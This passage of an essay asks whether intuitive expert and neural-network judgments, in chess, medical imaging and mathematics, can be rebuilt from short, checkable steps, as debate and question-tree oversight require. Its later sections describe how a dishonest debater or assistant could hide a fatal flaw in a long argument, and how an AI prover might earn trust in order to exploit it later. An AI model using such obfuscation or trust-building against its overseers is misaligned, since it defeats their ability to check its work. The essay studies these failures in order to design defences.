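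Most of the many candidate ideas were useless. To test whether an idea was teachable, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the relevant positions. They trained it on some examples of the idea and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining ideas because patterns in human games could describe them just as well as patterns in AlphaZero's own games.

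Finally, they tried to teach the surviving ideas to people. The four volunteers were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the world's best players. Each worked on three or four ideas, with four puzzles for each idea. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied the lines that AlphaZero had calculated for them, and finally solved new puzzles on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in a preprint of the study, gave the scores as percentages:

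| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Their combined total rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Scores rose on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which is all the results support, since one puzzle changes most of these scores by eight percentage points. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random.

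A more serious problem is that no grandmaster solved both sets without the lesson in between. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a strong player might simply start to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible to it, since they routinely look for unobvious ideas. When the researchers taught the early version of AlphaZero, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison, and it improved much less. The same comparison with people would show whether the grandmasters had learned particular ideas or just a general attitude.

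If the grandmasters did learn the ideas, they learned them from examples, because the method doesn't produce a description in words and nobody told them which puzzles belonged together. The queen sacrifice described earlier comes from a line in one of these puzzles. The grandmaster who saw that puzzle chose a natural developing move instead, but could afterwards explain in detail why provoking the pawn to h6 was clever. A second puzzle on the same idea involved pushing a pawn in front of White's own king. Each move makes sense once someone explains it, but Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two have in common. This grandmaster's score on puzzles about the idea rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

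This is only partly encouraging for question trees. People might use AlphaZero's lines to understand individual positions, and a library of such examples might teach an expert something new. But the learners here had decades of experience. A worker with 15 minutes and no feel for chess would probably get little from the same puzzles, and the researchers had no written rule to offer instead.

A grandmaster may see the right idea but not trust it. The players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the new puzzles but chose a different one. In one puzzle, a grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's pawn move because Black could reply by holding on to an extra pawn. AlphaZero's calculations went further and showed that Black's rook would end up badly placed.

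### Chess in sentences

Language models can write down their reasons, but *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* notes that one of their better chess results came without any reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct reached an estimated rating of about 1700, the level of a decent club player, by naming each move immediately. In a 2025 exhibition between reasoning models, illegal moves and simple blunders were still common, though OpenAI's o3 played well enough to win.

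The paper compares kinds of text for teaching a model to reason about chess. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5, a general model with seven billion weights, on different material. They then used reinforcement learning, in which each copy wrote out its reasoning and earned rewards for good answers. One kind of material gave only a position and the best move. Another gave the best line for the next four to six half-moves and the resulting change in evaluation. A third described a search in plain English, including the candidate moves, the replies, the value of each outcome and the reasons for abandoning bad lines. A program wrote these descriptions from Stockfish's calculations, so they contained no mistakes.

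The third kind is the closest to what a question tree would produce, and training on it hurt performance. The researchers suggest that the text had too much stock phrasing and too few moves and evaluations. Each copy in this comparison trained on 15 million tokens, so the result shows that written-out search is an inefficient way to teach a small model, but a larger model with more text might still learn from it.

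A model trained only on best moves played strongly, but during reinforcement learning it began to write reasoning that did not fit the moves it chose. Training on best lines gave similar strength, and the model's reasoning matched its moves. The strongest model learned from best moves first and best lines second, and it did better on several chess tests than gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model many times its size. A line of moves contains no general principles, but a reader can play through it and check each step, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's lines, so it is a better record than reasoning that contradicts the move. Still, agreement between reasoning and move is a weak test of understanding, because a model could choose a move in some other way and then write a line that fits it.

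## Can perceptual judgments be rebuilt from features people can name?

People who aren't allowed to see a whole photograph have to ask about its parts, because a photograph has no legal moves to search as a game does. Christiano thought in 2018 that this works to the extent that people have clear concepts for the visual features involved. Irving and colleagues tried a simpler version that used single pixels instead of concepts. The judge could see only four or six of the bright pixels in a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit.

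The judge was a small neural network trained on millions of examples with randomly chosen pixels. It identified the right digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% from four. Then two programs with access to the whole digit took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge picked whichever of the two digits it scored higher. The program arguing for the correct digit won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

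These figures overstate debate's accuracy, because the judge had two digits to choose from instead of ten. When Irving and colleagues kept all ten options open and counted every wrong answer as a win for the liar, accuracy was 74.4% and 59.7%. Those results are still 15 and 11.5 points better than with random pixels, even though a liar chose half the pixels. Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player couldn't refute a claim of 8 by pointing to a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke, and questions about a picture likewise have to cover what is missing from it.

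The game suggests that a few facts can help a lot if someone who can see the whole picture chooses them. But a tree would have to find those facts itself, as it would with the picture of the cat that Christiano debated. The honest player knew the answer and tested thousands of continuations against the judge before each move. The judge's way of combining six pixels was also a learned intuition that nobody had put into words.

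### Birds and knees

The first part of a concept bottleneck model scores named attributes from an image's pixels. The second part makes the decision using only those scores.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) compared this design with ordinary networks on two tasks. In the first, models graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten features such as bone spurs and a narrow gap between the bones. The typical error was 0.418 with the bottleneck and 0.441 without it, and one bottleneck model needed about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. This is the best case for naming features, but radiologists define the grade by these same features, so anyone who reads them correctly has nearly determined the grade.

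The second task was to identify 200 bird species from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wing is red. The ordinary network was wrong 17.5% of the time. A bottleneck model was wrong 24.0% of the time when Koh and colleagues trained its two parts separately, and 19.9% when they trained them together. But when the researchers moved each species to a different kind of background after training, the ordinary network's error rate rose to 62.7%, while the bottleneck models' rose to just under 50%.

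In both tasks, a trained network still answered every attribute question. The bottleneck therefore makes only the top of the question tree explicit, and nobody can say how the network decides that a wing is red. A person could easily judge the wing's color instead, and the chick sexers' "Does the bead bulge?" was so useful because a person could easily answer it too. But the model's accuracy would carry over only if its scores meant the same as a person's answers.

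### More than a yes or no

A network's answer to a question such as "Is the wing red?" often carries more information than a person's yes or no. The network might give 0.93 for one red-winged species and 0.97 for another. The second part of the model can then tell the two species apart using a question that has the same true answer for both. Researchers call this leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as accuracy beyond what the best possible rule could achieve with the true attributes. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead shuffles the attribute labels among the training pictures and trains the model again. The shuffled labels carry no information about the picture, so a model that depended on their meaning would do no better than guessing.

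Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, tested what amounts to a question tree on the same bird photographs. A crowd worker had answered the attribute questions for each photograph, and the researchers trained simple programs to name the species from those answers alone. The best program was right 37.5% of the time, far above the 0.5% that guessing would give but well below the 72.6% and 76.9% that two bottleneck models reached.

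Accuracy could be higher than 37.5%, because only one worker looked at each photograph and workers make mistakes. The questions are enough to tell the species apart. Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the answers that most workers gave for that species, and each of the 200 species had a different set, so a tree would never be wrong if it always received those answers. But about 18% of the workers' answers differed from the label for the species, for example because a branch hid the legs or because the female has different plumage. Asking more workers would correct careless mistakes but wouldn't help when part of the bird is hidden.

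A network can score the attributes of hidden legs by recognising the species first and filling in the attributes that go with it. Saralajew and colleagues found several signs of this. When they limited each score to a patch of the picture only 33 pixels wide, the share of birds that a simple rule could identify from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the scores for body attributes came from near the correct part of the body only 18% of the time, apparently because the head is a better clue to the species. In another model, blurring the relevant part of the bird lowered the attribute's score by an average of just 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who read a high score for "yellow belly" would wrongly assume that the model had found a yellow belly.

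The second of these models could also base its decision on hidden numbers behind each attribute. Trained on the workers' own answers, it identified 67.5% of the birds. A simple rule using only the model's attribute scores identified 52.2%. With those scores rounded to yes or no, the rule identified 38.8%, almost exactly what the workers' answers had supported. But a plainer model still gave 52.1% after rounding, because 112 yes-or-no answers can easily contain a hidden code.

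Other recent designs face the same trade-off. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) found that models with yes-or-no attributes leak less than those with graded scores, but often lose accuracy and are harder to train. In both kinds of model, the scores were often poorly connected to the right part of the picture. A small gap in accuracy between a bottleneck model and an ordinary network is therefore weak evidence that the named attributes were enough.

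### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists can sometimes tell that a picture is abnormal before they find a feature to report. *Finding cancer in mammograms* describes a 2013 experiment by Karla Evans and colleagues, who showed radiologists mammograms of both breasts for 0.25 to 2 seconds. The radiologists' sensitivity, *d*′, was about 0.7 for the shortest views and about 1 for the longest, where 0 means guessing. If half the pictures are abnormal and the viewer doesn't favor either answer, those values correspond to about 64% and 69% correct. Novices could not tell normal from abnormal mammograms. When radiologists were asked to mark the abnormality on a blank outline after a half-second view, they placed it no better than chance.

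A glimpse may contain some information about location. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* reports a later study in which breast-screening radiologists could both detect and locate a mass after a quarter of a second. Evans's pictures included tissue distortions as well as masses, and distortions may be harder to locate.

Radiologists can pick up a faint sign of abnormality in mammograms that contain no lump to notice, such as those of the healthy breast of a woman who has cancer in the other one. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) also found this ability with earlier mammograms that had been reported as normal, from women whose cancer appeared at a later screening. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (2021) found that unlimited viewing time neither strengthened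 the impression much nor eliminated it, and that untrained people performed at chance however long they looked.

The impression is also unreliable. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (2023), 39 radiologists rated the same pictures on two occasions, and only 13 of them were consistent enough to meet the usual minimum standard. Agreement between radiologists was 0.31, where 1 would be perfect. A tree could improve on that by treating the impression as a leaf question and averaging the replies. If 0.31 describes single readers, the average of ten would have a reliability of:

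10 × 0.31 / (1 + 9 × 0.31) ≈ 0.82

This would make the answer steadier, though not necessarily more accurate, and nobody would learn what the radiologists were responding to. So far, people have taught this skill with examples instead of descriptions. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (2023) gave people 6,470 views with feedback over about nine hours. Some of them learned to sense the abnormality, but the skill faded without practice.

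### What the retina gives away

Neural networks have found signals in medical images that experts did not know were there. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks could predict a patient's sex, which eye doctors can't normally tell from such a photograph. Given photographs of a randomly chosen man and woman, they rated the man's as more likely to be male 97% of the time (an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5). Maps of the regions that mattered most for the prediction mainly marked the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, but did not show which features there the networks used.

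A Japanese group had some success identifying sex from features that doctors already measure, such as the shape of the disc, the angles of the blood vessels and the colour of the surrounding area. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) reports that a formula combining them reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (2024) cites a later formula that identified the sex correctly in 80.4% of cases.

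Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, started instead with their own neural network, which identified a person's sex correctly 82.9% of the time. They covered small areas of each photograph with a grey square to see which ones changed the network's answer, and the area around the optic disc mattered most. They then marked the disc by hand in 15,000 photographs, but its size and position barely distinguished men from women. Finally, they looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified with confidence and noticed that the angle between certain blood vessels tended to be wider in men.

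Dieck and colleagues ran an online quiz to test whether people could use this angle. Around 200 people took a short lesson, practised on 50 photographs with feedback, and then judged 50 more. They averaged 54% correct. Pooling their answers gave 58%, and the best individuals reached about 70%. Eye doctors did no better than the other participants.

The table compares these results with those of two other networks. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* (2024) describes the network trained on 174,000 photographs, whose accuracy fell to 78.6% on photographs from another source.

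| What made the judgment | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on 1.8 million photographs | 0.97 | – |
| Network trained on 174,000 photographs | 0.93 | 86.5% |
| Dieck and colleagues' network | – | 82.9% |
| Network trained on 3,300 photographs | 0.73 | – |
| First formula with named features | 0.78 | – |
| Later formula with named features | – | 80.4% |
| People after a short lesson | – | 54% |

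The patient groups differ, so small gaps in the table mean little. But the formulas came much closer to the networks than people did. This suggests that people lost accuracy mostly by judging an angle by eye and relying on it alone, and less by using features they could name.

A Canadian group had better results with training. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used a network to suggest visible differences, then checked them on new photographs. According to *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries*, a conference abstract about the same work, five of nine held up. In men, the blood vessels were longer, had more nodes and branches, and covered more of one quadrant, and the area around the disc was darker. The researchers taught these features to 26 eye doctors, who had been guessing at random and did much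 better afterwards.

We can't tell from that improvement of 2.63 standard deviations how many photographs the doctors got right. If their scores were all very similar, it could be a rise from 50% to 60%. The features also came from the weakest network in the table, which was trained on 3,300 photographs (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*). The features probably leave out much of what the strongest network used.

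### Race in an X-ray

Named features have explained far less in the case of race. In *Reading Race* (a 2021 preprint, published in 2022 with Judy Gichoya as first author), Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists can't do. For Black patients, the networks reached AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, and almost the same on X-rays from other hospitals.

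The researchers tested the obvious explanations one at a time. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses at most 0.61, and breast density in mammograms 0.54. Dimming the brightest parts of the chest X-rays, which removes information about bone density, left the AUC at 0.94 or above. Hospital equipment probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because in two of the collections all the patients were X-rayed in the same places by the same procedures.

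The researchers could not trace the signal to any one part of the picture either. They divided each X-ray into nine squares, and blacking out any one of them left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. A network given only one square from the top row still reached 0.87 or 0.88. They also filtered out the large shapes until radiologists could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray, and the networks still did well.

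A tree limited to named features would lose this signal, which in medicine could be an advantage. Banerjee and colleagues showed that a network trained only to find disease had also learned enough to predict race, with an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. If such a network relied on race and misdiagnosed people as a result, a radiologist looking at the same X-rays could not tell. A bottleneck model might not prevent this, since its attribute scores could also carry information about race, but people who answered the questions themselves would not have that information to pass on.

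### Unnamed so far, or too weak to name?

When named features fall short, researchers may not have found the right ones yet, or the judgment may rest on so many weak signals that no list of manageable length would capture it. People do make some judgments by combining weak signals. *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* (2017) notes that people recognise a face as male or female from distances, contrasts, shapes and hair together, although each cue is unreliable by itself.

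A rough calculation shows how long such a list might be. If *n* signals are independent and each has a sensitivity of *d*′, the best way of combining them has a sensitivity of:

*d*′ × √*n*

The quiz score of 54% corresponds to a *d*′ of about 0.2. It would take about 90 features that weak to match Dieck and colleagues' network, and about 177 to match the one with an AUC of 0.97. A tree could include 177 questions, so weak signals alone don't rule out rebuilding the judgment. Confirming any one feature would take about 400 photographs of each sex. But somebody has to think of each feature first, and real features overlap, so more would be needed. The number would double if people's measurement errors were as large as the natural differences between eyes.

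For the retina, both explanations probably apply. Researchers found several usable features within a few years of Poplin's result, so at least part of what was missing had only lacked a name. But each feature is weak, and Dieck and colleagues suspect that others may be "unconceivable to us". A ninth of an X-ray carries most of the signal for race, so that signal isn't spread too thinly over the picture. It could be a texture that someone will eventually describe, or many faint cues that occur in every ninth. The early impression of a mammogram seems more likely to come from a signal spread through the tissue, because it appears even in the healthy breast.

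Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding measured features to a formula one at a time and comparing it with a network on the same photographs. A few large gains would mean that the features had only lacked names, while many tiny ones would point to weak signals. Even a formula that matched the network would only partly pass the understanding test, because a reader could see that long blood vessels count towards "male" but would not know why men have them.

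## Are some correct judgments without a short justification?

Neural networks can tell a man's retina from a woman's, and so far people can explain only part of how they do it. A correct judgment might lack a short justification because other people can't see how someone reached it, even though they can check it afterwards. The justification might also exist but take millions of simple steps, or it might be a sum of thousands of signals that each mean almost nothing alone. Long arguments are hard to trust even when they are honest, because people can also build long arguments for wrong answers without anyone being able to find the flaws.

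### Ramanujan's street

A friend once gave the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan a puzzle. The houses on a street are numbered from 1 to *n*, and the numbers before house *x* have the same sum as the numbers after it. If the street has between 50 and 500 houses, what are *n* and *x*? Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He explained that he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then it "came to my mind".

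Alex Zhu retold this story in 2019 in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* Zhu thought that reasoning in explicit verbal steps could verify Ramanujan's results, but saw no reason to expect it to reproduce the insight behind them. This answer takes a minute to verify, because one only has to check that on a street of *n* = 288 houses, the numbers on each side of house *x* = 204 add up to 20,706.

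The puzzle itself is weak support for Zhu, because an ordinary mathematician can also find the answer in steps. The condition on the totals rearranges to:

(2*n* + 1)² − 2(2*x*)² = 1

So (2*n* + 1)/(2*x*) has to be very close to √2. The best fractions for √2 come from the continued fraction 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)), and every second one solves the puzzle: 3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408. The fraction 577/408 gives *n* = 288 and *x* = 204. Zhu's better evidence is the rest of Ramanujan's work. He recorded nearly 3,900 results. Mathematicians have proved almost all of them, which is much easier than coming up with them, but Zhu knew of nobody since Ramanujan who had worked in the same style.

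Computers can now check a proof before anyone has understood it. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports an example from October 2026, when OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best solution to many optimisation problems. OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. Lean can check the proof without anyone understanding why that construction works, so mathematicians can rely on the theorem first and come to understand the proof later.

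### How much would an overseer have to know?

Zhu asked about Ramanujan because Christiano wanted HCH to have a property he called ascription universality. A question tree has this property if it knows everything relevant that the computation it supervises can be said to know. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano accepts any reasonable way of inferring what a computation "knows". For instance, someone might infer from a chess program's moves that it believes a pawn is worth three spare moves.

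The definition then compares beliefs from the viewpoint of an observer. With *E* for the observer's best estimate, *T* for the tree's beliefs, *C* for the computation's beliefs and *F* for any simple fact about the two, the tree "dominates" the computation if, for every quantity *X*:

*E*[*X* | *F*] = *E*[*T*(*X*) | *F*]

An observer who has heard both opinions should need only the tree's. Suppose the tree gives a formula a 60% chance of being true, while an AI theorem-prover that reasons like Ramanujan behaves as if it were certain. If the observer would then settle on 95%, the tree has missed something that the prover picked up.

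Christiano hoped that the tree would need only a fixed multiple of the steps the computation takes. Wei Dai doubted this in a comment under Zhu's post. He guessed that the tree would have to work out how the prover operates and why its methods succeed, and then reason in the same way. The number of steps this takes could grow much faster than the prover's running time. For example, if a prover takes a million steps and the tree is allowed ten times as many, the tree has ten million steps, but it would need a trillion if understanding the prover takes the square of its running time. Dai added that an overseer who understood everything a model did during training would in effect be programming it by hand, one small change at a time, and that people have more efficient ways to write programs.

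Christiano replied that the overseer needs to know only which facts the model has learned and doesn't have to understand everything it does. Fitting a straight line to data by computer is much easier than choosing the line by hand, but the computer probably ends up with no information that its user lacks. An overseer may also trust an intuition "because it works". If people have checked 1,000 of the prover's formulas and found them all true, they can reasonably believe the next one without knowing where it came from.

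A good record isn't enough when the same intuition implies things that nobody can check. Dai pointed out that two explanations fit the record equally well: the prover is always right, or it is right only where people can check. The second explanation might keep a probability of almost 50%. Christiano thought it would be catastrophic only if the prover was earning trust in order to exploit it later. His reply makes the overseer's job easier when a system is harmless, but an overseer who doesn't yet know whether it is has to look inside it, and then Dai's worry about the resources required applies again.

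Christiano did not expect every good way of reasoning to have a clear argument for it. He described an imaginary program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large grid of numbers under certain constraints and reading its forecast from one corner. There is a mathematical reason why this might work, but it could be much harder to find than the program, and a version that people could follow might be much longer. The tree would have to learn from experience that the forecasts are good, then work out what the other numbers in the grid refer to. Christiano thought a careful reasoner could probably do this, though he called the discussion speculative.

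He also saw a conflict with his plan to keep questions short for security. With short questions, the tree loses know-how such as a translator's feel for a whole sentence. Someone who still has that know-how would not regard the tree as better informed in every respect, so by this definition the tree is no longer universal to that person.

### A win that takes 549 moves

Computers have worked out perfect play for chess positions with only a few pieces left. To build an endgame table, a program lists every checkmate, then every position from which one side can force checkmate in one move, then in two, and so on. Tables now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, or more than 400 trillion in total. In the longest win, the stronger side needs 549 moves to force checkmate against the best defence.

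Each entry is easy to justify from other entries. White wins in *n* moves if some move leads to a position where every reply by Black allows White to win in *n* − 1 moves or fewer. A beginner could check this for one position in a few minutes, given the entries for the positions that follow. A question tree with shared memory could therefore build the whole table, but at ten seconds per position, doing so would take more than 500 million working years.

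Every step of that justification makes sense, so the table passes the understanding test, taken literally. But it teaches a player very little about the plan. The chess writer Tim Krabbé wrote about an earlier record, a win in 262 moves with a rook and knight against two knights, that a grandmaster understands its moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday. Experts can also fail to find much shorter wins. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with a queen against a rook, with a computer using a table to defend. He could have won in 31 moves but failed to do so in 50. After studying the endgame he tried again and won on the 50th move.

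Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, wanted to know whether people could learn usable knowledge from such tables. One test was the endgame of two bishops against a knight. The tables had shown it to be a win in up to 66 moves, although chess books had long treated an important defensive position as a draw. John Roycroft, an endgame expert, studied it with access to the table. He could describe broad phases of the win but did not master it.

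Programs could also extract rules from tables, but people couldn't always understand the rules. In the early 1980s Ross Quinlan's program ID3 produced decision trees, which are branching series of tests, that quickly and accurately classified positions with a rook against a knight. Michie complained that chess players could make no sense of the trees. Alen Shapiro, who worked with Michie in Edinburgh, then tried splitting the problem first, for a king and rook against a king and a pawn one square from promotion. A chess expert divided the question of who wins into smaller questions with names that players would recognise, and the program learned a small decision tree for each one from examples. The finished system could print an explanation of its verdict in English.

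Shapiro's method is one of the clearest cases where decomposition made a machine's knowledge easier to understand. It depended on an expert who already had suitable concepts and on an endgame with only four pieces. The rules determined whether a position was won, but not how to win it. Nobody has done anything similar for the 549-move win, and there may be no set of concepts that would allow a short explanation of it.

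Researchers at ARC, a non-profit that Christiano founded, are more hopeful that explanations exist. They work from a "no-coincidence principle", the idea that any behaviour that would be very unlikely by chance has a structural reason. One of them gives AlphaZero as an example. In principle, a short program containing the rules of the game, the learning algorithm and the random starting numbers describes the trained network completely. But someone has to repeat the training to learn anything about the network from that program, just as someone with only the rules of chess has to rebuild the endgame table. The researcher suggests adding longer programs that run faster, but says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. Even if the approach works, a computer may be able to use an explanation that means little to a person.

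### Ten thousand weak cues

A judgment can also depend on so many weak signals that any short summary leaves out nearly everything. Suppose a network sorts cases into two equally common classes using 10,000 independent cues. On each cue, the averages of the two classes differ by only 0.03 standard deviations. By the same square-root rule as for the features of the retina, adding up all the cues separates the classes by:

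0.03 × √10,000 = 3 standard deviations

With the dividing line halfway between the two averages, the judge is right about 93% of the time. Using only some of the cues gives much worse results:

| Cues used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.6% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 93% |

The hundred best reasons behind one of the network's verdicts would hardly support it, but the full list of reasons is explicit. A tree could put each of the 10,000 cues to a different person, have 100 people add up 100 answers each, and have one more person add the subtotals. At ten seconds per cue and ten seconds per addition, one case would take about 56 hours of labour. So the tree passes the reach test if somebody has supplied the cues and their weights. People would understand each addition, but no one could give a reason for the verdict in a sentence.

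The tree could still work with rough answers. If each person reported only whether a cue was above or below the halfway point, accuracy would fall from 93% to about 88%. It would also fall to about 88% if people measured exactly but had the direction wrong for a tenth of the cues. To get the direction right for nine cues in ten, researchers would need about 3,650 labelled cases from each class. They could use the same cases for every cue, but someone would still have to think of 10,000 cues to measure.

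The example depends heavily on the cues being independent. If every pair had a correlation of just 0.01 within each class, accuracy with all 10,000 would fall to 56%, the same as with 100 independent cues. Features of a real face or X-ray are far more correlated than that. A network that gets 93% right on real pictures therefore probably uses some stronger cues, or combines features in ways that a simple sum would miss. That makes a readable explanation somewhat more likely than the calculation suggests, at least for part of the judgment.

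### A flaw that nobody can find

A long justification is useful only if people can trust it without reading all of it. Researchers hoped that in a debate, an honest debater would lead the judge to the flawed step in a dishonest argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this often failed when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

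RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number, is a simple example. A quick test proves that it has smaller factors, but nobody knows what they are. The dishonest debater says it has none, picks some number *X*, and claims that there is no prime factor below *X* and none above *X*. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which. Anyone who could always tell could find a factor by repeating the question on smaller and smaller ranges.

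Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for defending a false claim *F*. The debater picks a statement *A* that has about a 50% chance of being true, then argues for both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". If *A* is true, the second claim is false, and if *A* is false, the first one is. The debater then splits each of these claims in the same way. After 20 rounds, the argument has about a million steps, exactly one of which is false. A judge who checks 10,000 of them at random has a 1% chance of finding the false one. Otherwise, every step the judge checks is correct, as it would be in an honest argument.

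If a false conclusion required at least 500 of the million steps to be wrong, the same 10,000 checks would find a mistake more than 99% of the time. But many honest arguments are also fragile. Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments about their physics questions had around 30 claims before they were half finished, and that judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side.

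Intuitive judgments are particularly hard to justify briefly. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident much more often than they can write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An expert may reach a judgment by recognising a familiar pattern, while the written argument uses completely different reasoning, so experience with the pattern doesn't help the expert find a flaw in the argument. For example, a physicist may feel that an approach will make a problem messy but be unable to prove it to a judge. Barnes added in the comments that debate probably doesn't work very well for knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data.

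*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how the same gap could arise in a language model. Training may give the model a shortcut that takes very few steps, while the version people can judge is as long as all the training data. If a shortcut had 1,000 steps and each expanded into 1,000 steps that people could check, the full argument would again have a million. Expanding only the steps that somebody objects to would save most of the work, provided the objector knows which steps to challenge.

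Question trees have the same weakness even without a debate. Barnes explained that a tree could split a question into subquestions that the assistants don't know how to answer. People may be unable to tell this tree from one that split the question well and got the right answer, unless they expand both trees in full. A dishonest assistant could exploit this, but an honest one could also produce such a tree by accident.

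### Asking for probabilities

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain a method they developed with Georgios Piliouras to keep a debater from winning with an argument whose flaw nobody can find. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, says how likely each is to be true, without having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Alice earns points when she is right about Bob's mistakes and loses them when she is wrong. A person judges the last claim.

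Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice says that his estimate for one of them is too low, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 points and a 10% chance of losing 0.9:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice gains nothing on average, so hiding the flaw from both of them no longer helps her. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that Bob can always find estimates good enough for this without using much more computation than Alice. But the bound on his computation grows very quickly with the number of subclaims in each round, so Alice has to split her claim into only a few parts at a time.

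The method can also reject a correct argument. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the main claim requires every one of them. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives the main claim a probability of zero even though it is true, but he is off by only ten percentage points on each subclaim. Alice can win very little by exposing such small errors.

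Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the main claim. If every estimate is off by at most *ε*, the error in the conclusion must be no more than:

*ρ* × *ε*

A low *ρ* means a stable argument. In the example with ten subclaims, *ρ* is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this kind of argument with a claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of the studies support it, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so Bob can't reverse the verdict without being off by about 25 percentage points on each supporting study, and *ρ* is 4. A tree with five levels of ten subclaims has 100,000 leaves. Training on it would need roughly 1,000 debates to get a useful signal if *ρ* were 4. If *ρ* were 10, it would need roughly 100,000, so debate would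 save nothing over checking every leaf.

The 2026 revision corrects an error in the proof's earlier definition of stability. Under the revised result, an honest Bob can still defeat false arguments on average when stability fails, so the method remains safe. But Alice may also lose when she is right, so the method needs stability to be useful.

### Would an intuitive judgment be stable?

An intuition that depends on one decisive fact would be stable. In the sentence about the teacher who can't bear children, the words "gave up teaching" settle the meaning almost by themselves, and Bob would have to be badly wrong about them to reverse the translation. The judgment that a chess sacrifice works is often less stable. If the sacrifice works only when ten separate conditions hold, a mistake about any one of them changes the verdict, as in the example with ten subclaims.

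The judgment based on 10,000 weak cues does even worse. If people answer yes or no to each cue, a typical member of the class gets about 5,060 answers in favour, only 60 more than half. Bob could reverse the verdict by being off by about 1.2 percentage points on each of those answers, so *ρ* is about 84. A tree of honest people could easily add up the cues, but the same sum would be a poor argument if the estimator were dishonest, because the evidence in favour, though plentiful, barely outweighs the evidence against.

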